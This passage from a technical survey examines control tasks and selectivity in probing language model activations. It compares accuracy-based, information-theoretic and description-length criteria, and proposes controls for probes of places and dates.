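| Parent, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Parent, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

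On parts of speech, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raises accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task, from 97.2% to 97.3%, but by 21.6 points on the control task. The extra 0.1 could easily be memorization, though a reader without the control result might take it as a sign that a little of the information is encoded non-linearly. The linear probe memorizes too, since it gets 71.2% of the meaningless labels right. A probe can score well on the control task by storing labels for just a small number of common words, because those words make up much of any text.

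In finding the parent, however, the MLP probes gain three to five points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and that a researcher might then reasonably prefer an MLP and tune its settings for selectivity.

### Which limits made probes more selective

Probes are usually regularized to close the gap between training and test scores. Closing that gap does not ensure selectivity, because a label the probe has memorized for a word is as useful on the test sentences as in training. In the four-place example, the near-duplicate place names made cross-validation misleading for the same reason.

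Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP lost 0.1 points on the real task, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6. Ten numbers are apparently enough to distinguish the 45 tags but not thousands of words. Limiting the linear probe to ten intermediate sums had a similar effect and brought its control accuracy down to 64.0. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the commonly used hidden layers of several hundred units were far too large.

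Weight decay, which like the ridge penalty discourages large weights, helped most with finding the parent. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. It worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and Hewitt and Liang had no way to know that range in advance.

Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective. A probe can learn a rule such as "words after 'the' are usually nouns or adjectives" from a few examples, but it needs at least one example of each word to learn that word's random label. On the parent task, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy on the real labels too much to be worth using.

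Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both part-of-speech MLPs. It did raise the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7, more than twice what the bilinear probe reached with the weight decay Hewitt and Liang chose for it. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on the part-of-speech probes but made the MLP probes for parents somewhat more selective.

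### Two layers that trade places

Several studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer was better for part-of-speech tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with a network that had random weights in its context layers but kept ELMo's trained word vectors. The control accuracies below are calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity.

| Activations | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | MLP: real | Control | Selectivity |
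|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gives 0.6 points higher accuracy than the second, but the second gives 5.4 points higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer's activations because it is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech. An MLP probe is also more accurate on the untrained network than on ELMo's second layer. But word identity is much easier to recover from the untrained network, so probes on the second layer must be getting more of their accuracy from other information. The second layer's lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that it learned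 nothing about parts of speech.

The reversal does not hold for every probe. On the parent task, the MLP probe shows it, with selectivities of −1.0 on the first layer and 1.4 on the second, but the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2. The blog post says only that the result reopens the question of which layer is better.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) returned to the question with a more direct method. They trained one linear probe on ELMo's context-free word vector and another on the word vector together with a layer's activation, so that the difference between them measures only what the layer adds. For a coarse set of part-of-speech tags, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. When they gave the second probe the layer's activation alone, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16, so including the word vector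 halved the first layer's lead but didn't reverse it. Selectivity was right as a sign of a problem with the comparison, but using it to rank the layers would have put them in the wrong order.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues think the whole approach penalizes the wrong thing. They start from the idea that probing is an attempt to find out how much information activations carry about a property, and that information theory already has a definition of this, mutual information:

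mutual information = H(tag) − H(tag | activation)

H(tag) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing the activation, in bits, and H(tag | activation) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. A probe assigns a probability to each tag, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. On new data,

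cross-entropy = H(tag | activation) + shortfall

The shortfall, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because it is never negative, H(tag) minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(tag) at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weakened probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits would have shown only that they carry at least 3.11 bits, which is true but less informative. On this view, a researcher should always use the best-scoring probe, however large, and it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the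 property or the probe has learned the task. Accordingly, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

They also see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing, since knowing a language includes knowing thousands of words by heart. And they find the control task unnatural. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it", but a control task gives it the same label in both, so a lookup table beats any probe that pays attention to context.

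Pimentel and colleagues argue that activations can't hold more information than the text that produced them. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on a message can add information about anything outside it. If every sentence also produces different activations, as is almost certain for a model like BERT, then somebody with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from its activations. The sentence and its activations therefore carry exactly the same information about syntax, and no experiment is needed to show it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their own definition, the search for syntax in these activations is "nonsensical".

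The same problem arises for geography. Anybody with an atlas can find the latitude of "Dallas County, Iowa" from the name alone. Any network that keeps different names distinct, even one with random weights, preserves all the information in the name. If a coordinate probe were meant to estimate mutual information, every language model would have a perfect map of all unambiguously named places, and the probe could not show what a model had learned from training.

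### Ease of extraction and usable information

It seems more sensible to conclude that mutual information is the wrong target, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues did in their reply. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. The more useful quantity is how much easier the language model has made the information to extract. Pimentel and colleagues had already acknowledged that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, but they objected that, with one possible exception, nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction.

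The exception was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their definition looks like mutual information, except that it fixes in advance a family V of permitted probes, for example all linear ones:

usable information = H_V(label) − H_V(label | activation)

Here H_V(label | activation) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in the family V can reach, and H_V(label) is the lowest that any can reach while ignoring the activation. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information, which computation can't increase, by the data-processing inequality. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for readers who can't break the code. A language model may likewise turn a name into an activation from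 which a linear probe can predict latitude, even though no linear probe could predict it from the name itself.

Xu and colleagues prove that if V contains linear functions whose errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, usable information equals the best R² times the variance of the target. For a coordinate such as latitude, the R² of a linear probe therefore already estimates how much linearly usable information the activations carry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same distinction between total and usable information, and notes that a property may be fully present in the activations but encoded so non-linearly that a simple probe can recover little of it.

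This rebuts the claim that bigger probes are always better, but it doesn't follow that the simplest probe is best. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show why in *Pareto Probing*. If a researcher judges representations only by how well very simple probes do on them, the winner on part-of-speech tagging is usually a one-hot vector, which has one component per word in the vocabulary and encodes only the word's identity. A very simple probe can use little beyond that identity, so it does best when the input gives it directly. *Pareto Probing* proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes, and one of its measures of complexity is the training accuracy a probe reaches on shuffled labels.

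Usable information is also only a partial defence of selectivity, because it justifies restricting the probe but not subtracting a control score. Once a researcher has drawn the random labels, the activations carry usable information about those too, because a linear probe that can identify the word can look up its label. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the definition of usable information also ignores how many examples the probe needed. That number is a large part of what separates learning a rule from storing a list, and it is better captured by description length, which counts the complexity of the probe as well as its errors.

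### Whether the two sides disagree in practice

Pimentel and colleagues also use a baseline, but they change the probe's input instead of the labels. Their control function replaces each activation with a less informative representation, such as a context-free vector for the same word, and they measure how much the cross-entropy rises. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that this measure and selectivity are nearly equivalent.

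They first rearrange the equations above:

cross-entropy = H(tag) − mutual information + shortfall

H(tag) is fixed by the data, so a low cross-entropy can come from informative activations or from a probe with a small shortfall. Zhu and Rudzicz think this justifies Hewitt and Liang's original question of whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task. It only partly does, because the shortfall can't go below zero, which means a better probe can approach the limit set by the activations but never pass it. The equation does show that two sets of activations may get different scores because the probe fits one of them better.

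Next, they measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, as the control task's cross-entropy minus the real task's. This works out as

mutual information − shortfall on the real task + shortfall on the control task + a constant

The control function gives an expression of the same form. If the randomization is perfect, the two criteria differ only by terms that don't depend on the probe. The derivation assumes that the activations carry no information about the control labels. That can't be true of Hewitt and Liang's version, because a probe reached 92.8% on it. But the amount of this information is the same for every probe on the same activations, so the argument still holds for choosing between probes.

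The experiments give much weaker support to the claim that the two criteria are almost equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, ranked them by each criterion, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation. The correlation between Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is about the same as the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those correlations are also tiny, between 0.06 and 0.18. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats that the two criteria are almost equivalent both theoretically and empirically, but the empirical claim is hard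 to reconcile with these correlations.

Selectivity rankings based on accuracy barely correlated with those based on cross-entropy (0.13, 0.06 and 0.06). A researcher who uses selectivity to choose a probe could therefore pick quite a different one depending on the measure, and should decide which measure to use before looking at the results.

The two criteria agreed on some broad trends. Probes scored better on both with a little weight decay, and those with a single hidden layer of 40 to 80 units scored better than larger networks or linear probes. Hewitt and Liang instead found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, so the best probe size evidently depends on the model and the data.

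### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. If control accuracy measured only the probe, it would be the same for any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and on a copy with its parameters reset to random values.

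| Probe | Trained: real | Control | Selectivity | Random: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |

The MLP's control accuracy fell by 24 points and the linear probe's by 13. A third method replaces the probe with trained vectors placed in front of the model's input, and its control accuracy fell from 74.5 to 7.7. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, at 19.8, but it also learned the least from the random model, which Li and colleagues regard as the mark of a good probe.

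With ELMo the effect was reversed, and control accuracy was highest on the untrained network. This is probably because the two studies randomized different parts of the network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized the context layers, which seem to obscure a word's identity less when they are random than when they are trained. Li and colleagues randomized everything, including the word vectors. In both cases the random labels are stored only in the probe, but control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can tell words apart, which is a property of the activations.

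This makes selectivity safest for comparing probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between layers or models may only mean that words are easier to identify in one of them, so it is better to report both the task and control scores than just the gap.

### What a low or a high selectivity justifies

When selectivity is low, the score on the real task is not by itself evidence about the model. For this reason, Nadaf rejected the results from all six models on a task that asks for an object's color. In every model, an MLP probe ranked the right color in its top ten at least 82% of the time, which would normally count as success, but the control probes did as well or better. Ten guesses probably cover most of the answers whatever the object is, because there are few common colors. Selectivity was high for one model on a task that asks for a word's category, where the probe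 scored at least 93% and the control at most 20%.

Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. On the same activations, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 and their MLP probe had 4.5. The MLP could have reached its score by memorizing, but there is no evidence that it did. Even a negative selectivity may reflect the task more than the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* found negative values throughout training for two properties of a word's place in the grammar of its sentence. These properties depend heavily on context, so a label tied to the word alone was easier for the probe to learn than the true one. The selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, which suggests that they were learning something about both properties.

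Reviews of the field tend to read a high selectivity more generously. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to show that the activations genuinely encode the property. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, says only that it suggests this, and treats whether the model uses the information as a separate question. The more cautious wording is right, because a high selectivity establishes only that the real labels were easier to learn than arbitrary ones. Any regularity linking the labels to the activations can make them easier to learn. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, although its context layers had learned nothing. Its word vectors come from spelling, which in English often indicates part of speech (most words ending in "-ly" are adverbs) but has no relation to the random labels.

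A coordinate probe could also be highly selective when the activations contain no map. If it predicts coordinates from country membership, it has to learn only one location per country for the real coordinates, but a separate location for each place when the coordinates are random. It would therefore score low on the control task, which makes its selectivity high.

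## Adapting control tasks to places and dates

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. A place in a coordinate dataset usually occurs only once, so it is in either the training set or the test set. Memorizing arbitrary coordinates for every training place therefore doesn't help a probe predict the arbitrary coordinates of a held-out place.

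This follows from the ceiling on control accuracy. When every held-out place is new, the probe can only guess, and for coordinates the best guess is the mean. Let z be a held-out place's arbitrary latitude, with mean μ and variance σ², and let f be the probe's prediction. Since z has no connection to f,

expected squared error = σ² + average of (f − μ)²

held-out R² = −[average of (f − μ)²] / σ²

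On average, then, the control score can't be positive, whether the probe is linear, an MLP or a lookup table. It is zero if the probe predicts the mean for every place, and it falls as the predictions spread out.

With a well-chosen penalty, the control score is close to zero, so selectivity is nearly equal to the real score. Without one, the control score drops far below zero, and subtracting it gives an overfitted probe a higher selectivity. For example, suppose an unpenalized linear probe with 2,700 weights is trained on 2,822 cities and would reach an R² of 0.9 with unlimited data. By the formulas for Gaussian features, it scores about −1.3 on the real coordinates of held-out cities and −22 on arbitrary ones. Its selectivity is 21, even though it predicts the real coordinates less accurately than guessing their mean would.

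*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* computes selectivity the same way for parts of speech and for word sequences. Words recur in the test text, but the sequences never do, and the paper itself notes in its appendix that memorizing can't help with them.

A probe trained on shuffled binary labels scores about 50% on held-out items however much it can memorize, but other studies treat a control score at chance as support for their probes. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which probes for how far ahead in time a text looks, says its shuffled-label control measures the accuracy a probe can reach from capacity alone. The control scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in every model and layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained ten probes per layer on shuffled labels, got about 50% at all 36 layers,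 and concluded that the real signal is a learned property of the concept. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) takes the same approach with an image benchmark, giving each question a fixed random answer from A to D and scoring the probe by cross-validation.

The mistake is easy to make because summaries of the method tend to leave out the requirement that inputs recur. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for instance, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning this requirement. Shuffling only the training labels and leaving the test labels intact wouldn't help either, because the predictions would still be unrelated to the test labels.

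A held-out control is useful only for detecting leaks between the training and held-out places. A leak shows up as a score clearly above zero over repeated draws.

### Permuted coordinates for 3,527 cities

The best-known control task for geography is in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021). The study covers 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, and 249 countries and territories, each represented by its central point. It compares five language models (two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2) with Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors.

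Liétard and colleagues put each name into three sentences, "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X". They averaged the activations of the last four layers over the tokens of the name, which gave vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers, compared with 300 for Word2Vec. They then trained two probes on a random 80% of the data, an MLP with 100 hidden units and a Lasso. A Lasso is a linear probe like ridge regression, but it penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They scored both probes by the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true locations.

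For the control, they randomly permuted the coordinates, retrained the probe, and averaged the error over ten permutations. They combined the two errors into what they call probe error reduction:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does no better on real coordinates than on permuted ones, and negative for one that does worse.

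| Probe | Names | Word2Vec | BERT | BERT-large | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Cities | 0.666 | 0.479 | 0.585 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.517 |
| MLP | Countries | 0.570 | 0.424 | 0.580 | 0.422 | 0.405 | 0.468 |
| Lasso | Cities | 0.498 | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.466 |
| Lasso | Countries | 0.395 | 0.394 | 0.465 | 0.349 | 0.378 | 0.454 |

With Word2Vec and the MLP probe, the average error for cities was a third of the control error. In absolute terms the predictions were poor. They usually put a city on the right continent but not much closer, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, that larger models encode more, and that none of them clearly beats static word vectors.

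### What probe error reduction measures

A permuted control can only guess on held-out cities, so the ratio compares the real error with that of an uninformed guess. An average error of 3,000 kilometres is hard to interpret without knowing that guessing would give 6,000. But the ratio doesn't measure how much the probe can memorize.

The algebra is simplest with squared errors, for which

probe error reduction = 1 − (1 − real R²) / (1 − control R²)

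If the control probe always guesses the mean, its R² is 0 and probe error reduction equals the real R². For an unpenalized linear probe, overfitting multiplies the real and control errors by the same factor, (n − 1)/(n − d − 1), which cancels. Probe error reduction then equals ρ, the R² that the probe would reach with unlimited data. The probe with 2,700 weights and a held-out R² of −1.3 would therefore have a probe error reduction of 0.9, the same as a probe trained on millions of cities. So probe error reduction doesn't penalize memorization, because it cancels out the drop in held-out score that memorization causes.

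Liétard and colleagues measured errors in kilometres and used penalized probes, so the cancellation isn't exact. Their results suggest that overfitting can even improve a probe's ratio. They report that the two kinds of probe had about the same errors overall, yet the MLP has the higher error reduction in all twelve comparisons in the table. If the errors on real coordinates were about equal, most of the difference must come from the MLP's larger errors on permuted coordinates.

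The effect is clearer in their population task. When they used the Lasso to predict countries' populations, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models but also the highest error reduction (0.372), because its control error was unusually high.

For a third task, predicting whether two countries share a border, they used ordinary selectivity. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for every model, as they expected for random yes-or-no labels, so subtracting it mostly added noise. BERT was slightly more accurate than Word2Vec, at 0.856 against 0.849, but Word2Vec was more selective because its control accuracy happened to be 0.49 and BERT's 0.51.

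All of this assumes that the test cities were new to the probe. The main text doesn't mention whether the three sentences about a city stayed on the same side of the train/test split. If they didn't, the probes on the language models could have memorized a city's coordinates from a training sentence and reproduced them for a test sentence. Word2Vec has only one vector per city and couldn't have gained from this, so a leak would have made the language models look better relative to Word2Vec.

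### Measuring the fit to the training places

The simplest way to measure memorization is to shuffle the coordinates among the training places, refit the probe with its settings unchanged, and record R² on those same places. For an unpenalized linear probe, this R² is about d/n, but for an MLP probe it has to be measured.

This number matters most for maps that include training places. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a ridge probe predicts the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan, and the published maps show both training and held-out intersections. This is harmless here because R² on the held-out intersections is 0.988. But if an MLP probe had a training R² of 0.99 on real coordinates and 0.95 on arbitrary ones, a map of its training places would look accurate no matter what the activations contained.

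A probe's fit to its training data doesn't show how much of its held-out score comes from memorization. If no held-out place appears in the training data under another name, none of the score comes from memorization, at least in the sense of recalling a stored location.

### Showing each place in several sentences

For memorization to help at test time, as it does for parts of speech, places from the training set have to appear again in the test set. A researcher can arrange this as follows.

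1. Write several sentences that end with the name and don't hint at the location, such as the three that Liétard and colleagues used.
2. Set some places aside completely. For the others, train the probe on some of the sentences and keep at least one sentence for testing.
3. Give each place one arbitrary pair of coordinates and use it in every sentence about that place.
4. Train one probe on the real coordinates and another on the arbitrary ones. Score both on the familiar places in the new sentence.
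5. Score the real probe on the places set aside, also in the new sentence.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores from step 4. The score from step 5 is the usual held-out R². A report should include all three scores.

The varying words must come before the name. In a model that processes text from left to right, such as Llama-2 or GPT-2, later words can't affect the activation at the name. "Lima is a city" and "Lima is a word" give identical activations there, so a probe trained on the first and tested on the second would be tested on its training data.

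The table shows an illustrative case with 2,822 training cities and unpenalized linear probes. One probe uses all 1,024 components of the activation and would reach an R² of 0.60 with unlimited data. The other uses only the 100 strongest components, which carry a little less information, and would reach 0.55. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the sentence does not affect the activation of the name. The figures come from the formulas for training and held-out R², not from an experiment.

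| Illustrative R² | 1,024 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cities, real coordinates | 0.745 | 0.566 |
| Familiar cities, arbitrary coordinates | 0.363 | 0.035 |
| Selectivity on familiar cities | 0.382 | 0.531 |
| Unseen cities, real coordinates | 0.372 | 0.533 |
| Unseen cities, arbitrary coordinates | −0.570 | −0.037 |
| Selectivity on unseen cities | 0.942 | 0.570 |
| Probe error reduction on unseen cities | 0.600 | 0.550 |

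The larger probe has the better real score on familiar cities, but memorization alone could achieve about half of that score. The smaller probe has better selectivity on familiar cities and a better real score on unseen cities. The larger probe does better on selectivity on unseen cities and on probe error reduction, so choosing by either of these measures would give the wrong probe for predicting the location of a new city.

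Three training sentences for each city would give 8,466 rows, but as long as the sentence hardly changes the activation, the probe still has only 2,822 locations to memorize, so n in d/n should be 2,822.

In practice the sentence does change the activation, so the control should score lower than the formula predicts. A low score can then mean that the probe memorized little, or that what it memorized in one sentence didn't transfer to another. The fit on the training sentences distinguishes the two. If that fit is high, the probe memorized the places, but what it memorized didn't transfer to the new sentence.

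No one appears to have published this control for places or dates. Nadaf's probes for word tasks come close, with eight sentence templates per word, but he split the data by word to stop memorized answers from carrying over.

### Choices in setting up the control

Permuting the real coordinates is usually better than inventing new ones. Uniformly random latitudes and longitudes would put most places in the sea and change the variance, so neither R² nor errors in kilometres would be comparable with the real task. Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags from the real distribution for a similar reason, though they add that the exact distribution isn't crucial. When no place is in both the training and test sets, permuting within each set separately is safest. When places recur, the researcher has to permute by place, not by row, so that each place always has the same false coordinates for the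 probe to memorize.

The control task should keep each latitude with its longitude. This doesn't change the expected R² for ridge probes that predict the two separately. It does matter for errors in kilometres, and for an MLP probe that predicts both coordinates from the same hidden layer, because such a probe can exploit the clustering of real places on land.

Dates are often heavily skewed. A list of historical figures might have a few people from 1000 BC and thousands from the last two centuries. Permuting the dates keeps this skew. The skew doesn't affect a linear probe's average training fit on permuted dates, but the fit varies more from one permutation to the next because a few extreme dates account for much of the variance. Populations have the same problem. The one negative value that Liétard and colleagues report, −0.242, is for a Lasso predicting countries' populations from Word2Vec.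 A researcher can replace dates with their ranks or with the logarithm of their distance from the present, as long as the real task uses the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, however, R² gives more weight to recent dates.

The control should normally keep the λ chosen for the real task, because it is meant to measure how much that particular probe can memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the study with random labels for positions in a model's reasoning, reused the real probe's penalty. Tuning λ again by cross-validation over places would select the largest value available, as in the four-place example. The control would then show no memorization, but for a different probe from the one that produced the real result. With repeated sentences, tuning λ again by leaving out one sentence at a time can be useful for finding the most that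 any ridge probe could memorize.

The same problem affects MLP probes that stop training when validation error stops falling. With arbitrary coordinates, validation error hardly falls, so training stops almost immediately. The control should train for as many steps as the real probe did.

The number of permutations to run depends on the probe. For a linear probe with tens of thousands of places, the training fit barely changes between permutations, so a handful is enough. Running a thousand also takes little compute, because the ridge solution multiplies the coordinates by a matrix that depends only on the activations and λ and so needs computing only once. MLP probes need retraining for each permutation, and ten runs is common. Ten permutations can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

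The spread between runs of a control can matter more than the average. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) build a time axis without training a probe. They take the vectors of some early and some late texts, subtract one group from the other, and rank all the texts along the resulting axis. As a control, they label randomly chosen days of news as early or late regardless of date, and expect the ranking's correlation with the true dates to be near zero. The average over many draws should be near zero. But if the vectors do encode time, and the "early" days in one draw happen to be mostly late ones, the axis will point backwards and the correlation will be clearly negative. A single draw could therefore look like a failed control or a lucky success.

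A difference in R² is easy to interpret as the final score when both R² values come from familiar places and neither is negative. A ratio of errors suits kilometres and years better, but the control error shouldn't vary from model to model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probes models of simulated environments for positions and velocities, and divides every error by that of one shared control. The control is a probe that receives the simulator's true state and learns shuffled targets, so its error doesn't depend on the model being tested. A model's ratio therefore can't improve just because its activations make a control probe overfit.

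A negative control R² should never be subtracted as it stands. On unseen places, it only measures how widely the control probe's guesses scatter, so the proper comparison is with guessing the mean, which scores zero. The raw value is still worth reporting, because a strongly negative one suggests that the penalty is too weak. On familiar places, a negative value means that what the probe stored led to worse predictions in the new sentence than guessing the mean, which can fairly be counted as no usable memorization.

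### Shuffling within groups

A control can also be informative on unseen places if some other property recurs. In the study of a model's reasoning, each probe was scored on new questions, but the positions in the reasoning were familiar, since the reasoning for most questions has a 20th token. When all activations at a position shared one random label, the control probes for Llama 3.1 8B reached an average AUROC of 0.615. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes had memorized labels for positions and could use them on new questions. Shuffling the real labels within each position gave a control AUROC of 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real probes.

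For places, a natural recurring property is the country. Shuffling coordinates among the places in each country preserves the country's location but removes any finer geographic information. The held-out score on this control is therefore what a probe can achieve by knowing only the country. This score can be very high, because predicting the average location of the true country already gives an R² of 0.96. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude is within countries, so even a model with a detailed map would beat the control by at most a few hundredths of R². It is better to compare how well the probes trained on real and shuffled coordinates make predictions that correlate with the true coordinates within each country. For dates, the equivalent control shuffles within centuries. Giving whole countries arbitrary locations is a different control, which tests whether the probe itself can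 supply the layout of the world.

Sometimes the items to be shuffled come in blocks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes to follow a quantity that changes along a sequence, such as how deeply nested the current bracket is. Its control gives each sequence another sequence's full series of labels, so the labels still depend on position in the same way. Across ten permutations and three training runs, the bracket control scored between 24.2% and 24.3%, almost exactly what position alone predicts, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%. In the New York data, the blocks would be building complexes. If the control moves all the buildings of a complex to the same arbitrary location and then scores above zero on held-out buildings, some complexes must have buildings in both the training and held-out sets.

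### What recent studies report

The table lists the checks used in several studies of places and dates, along with the number of training items and the vector length. The items in Tehenan and colleagues' study are objects such as cups and tables.

| Study | Training items (n) | Vector length (d) | Check on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liétard and colleagues | 2,822 cities | 300 to 1,024 | Permuted coordinates, scored on held-out cities |
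| Gurnee and Tegmark | 31,668 world places | 4,096 to 8,192 | Fewer components; whole countries held out |
| Barenholtz | About 31,000 world places | 4,096 | Static word vectors |
| Garg | About 31,000 world places | 4,096 | Spelling of the names |
| Tehenan and colleagues | 55 objects | 3,072 | Linear probe taken to be simple enough |
| *The Other Mind* | About 500,000 pairs of years | Up to 8,192 | Adjusted R² |
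| Feuerstein and colleagues | About 2,000 days of news | 768 to 1,536 | Axes built from random days |

Tehenan and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect accuracies raise the risk of overfitting, but argue that a linear probe is too simple for this to be a concern. However, the probe has 3,072 weights for each spatial relation, so it could still overfit. Their sentences have the form "The cup is above the table", and the probe has to recover the relation. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang would have given each relation an arbitrary label, such as "left" for "above" in every sentence. The probe would still have only the same few words to tell apart, so it should score about as well as on the real task, and selectivity would be close to zero. The reported accuracy may therefore reflect only which relation word the sentence contained.

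*The Other Mind* uses adjusted R², which corrects for the fit that a linear probe with the same number of weights would get by chance. With 500,000 pairs, the correction is tiny. But about a thousand different years are enough to make that many pairs, and each year then appears in about a thousand of them. A probe with several thousand weights might memorize something about each year and use it in every pair that includes that year. To measure this, a researcher could give each year an arbitrary position on the timeline, train the probe on the distances between those positions, and test it on pairs it hasn't seen.

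*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses even fewer distinct dates, fitting a linear readout to the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. A linear probe with 34 or more weights can normally fit 35 arbitrary values exactly, so its training R² on one activation per year would be 1 regardless of what the model represents.

Several other studies change the model instead of the labels. For Manhattan's intersections, the same ridge probe explained about half the variance on a model with random weights (0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude). A control with permuted labels would have scored zero or less and so would not have revealed this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) also uses a randomly initialized model, along with random subspaces. It tests whether swapping part of the activation between prompts changes the model's tense, which never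 happened in the untrained model. Chu and colleagues compare their tuned models with the untuned originals.

Some existing data would suit a repeated-context control without new sentences. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe predicts grid coordinates from a model trained on routes through the grid, and the same point can occur in many routes. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) probes for a model's position at each step of a route, and finds that MLP probes predict coordinates more accurately than linear ones. If the same locations occur in both the training and the test routes, some of that advantage could come from memorization. Retraining both probes on fixed arbitrary coordinates for each location would show how much.

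## Measuring description length instead of accuracy

A held-out R² of 0.88 measures how well a probe predicts after training, but not how much training data it needed. One probe may reach that score after a few hundred places and another only after ten thousand. Control tasks measure this difference indirectly, by testing whether the probe could have learned arbitrary labels as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the difference in bits.

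### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, the sender can use short codes for the labels to which the probe assigns high probability. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. Nobody has to send anything, because only the length of the code matters.

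However, the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, since training it requires the labels, so the sender has to send the probe as well. A probe that predicts well by storing thousands of separate labels takes many bits to send. The total length of the message, called the description length, is therefore short only if a simple rule links the activations to the labels.

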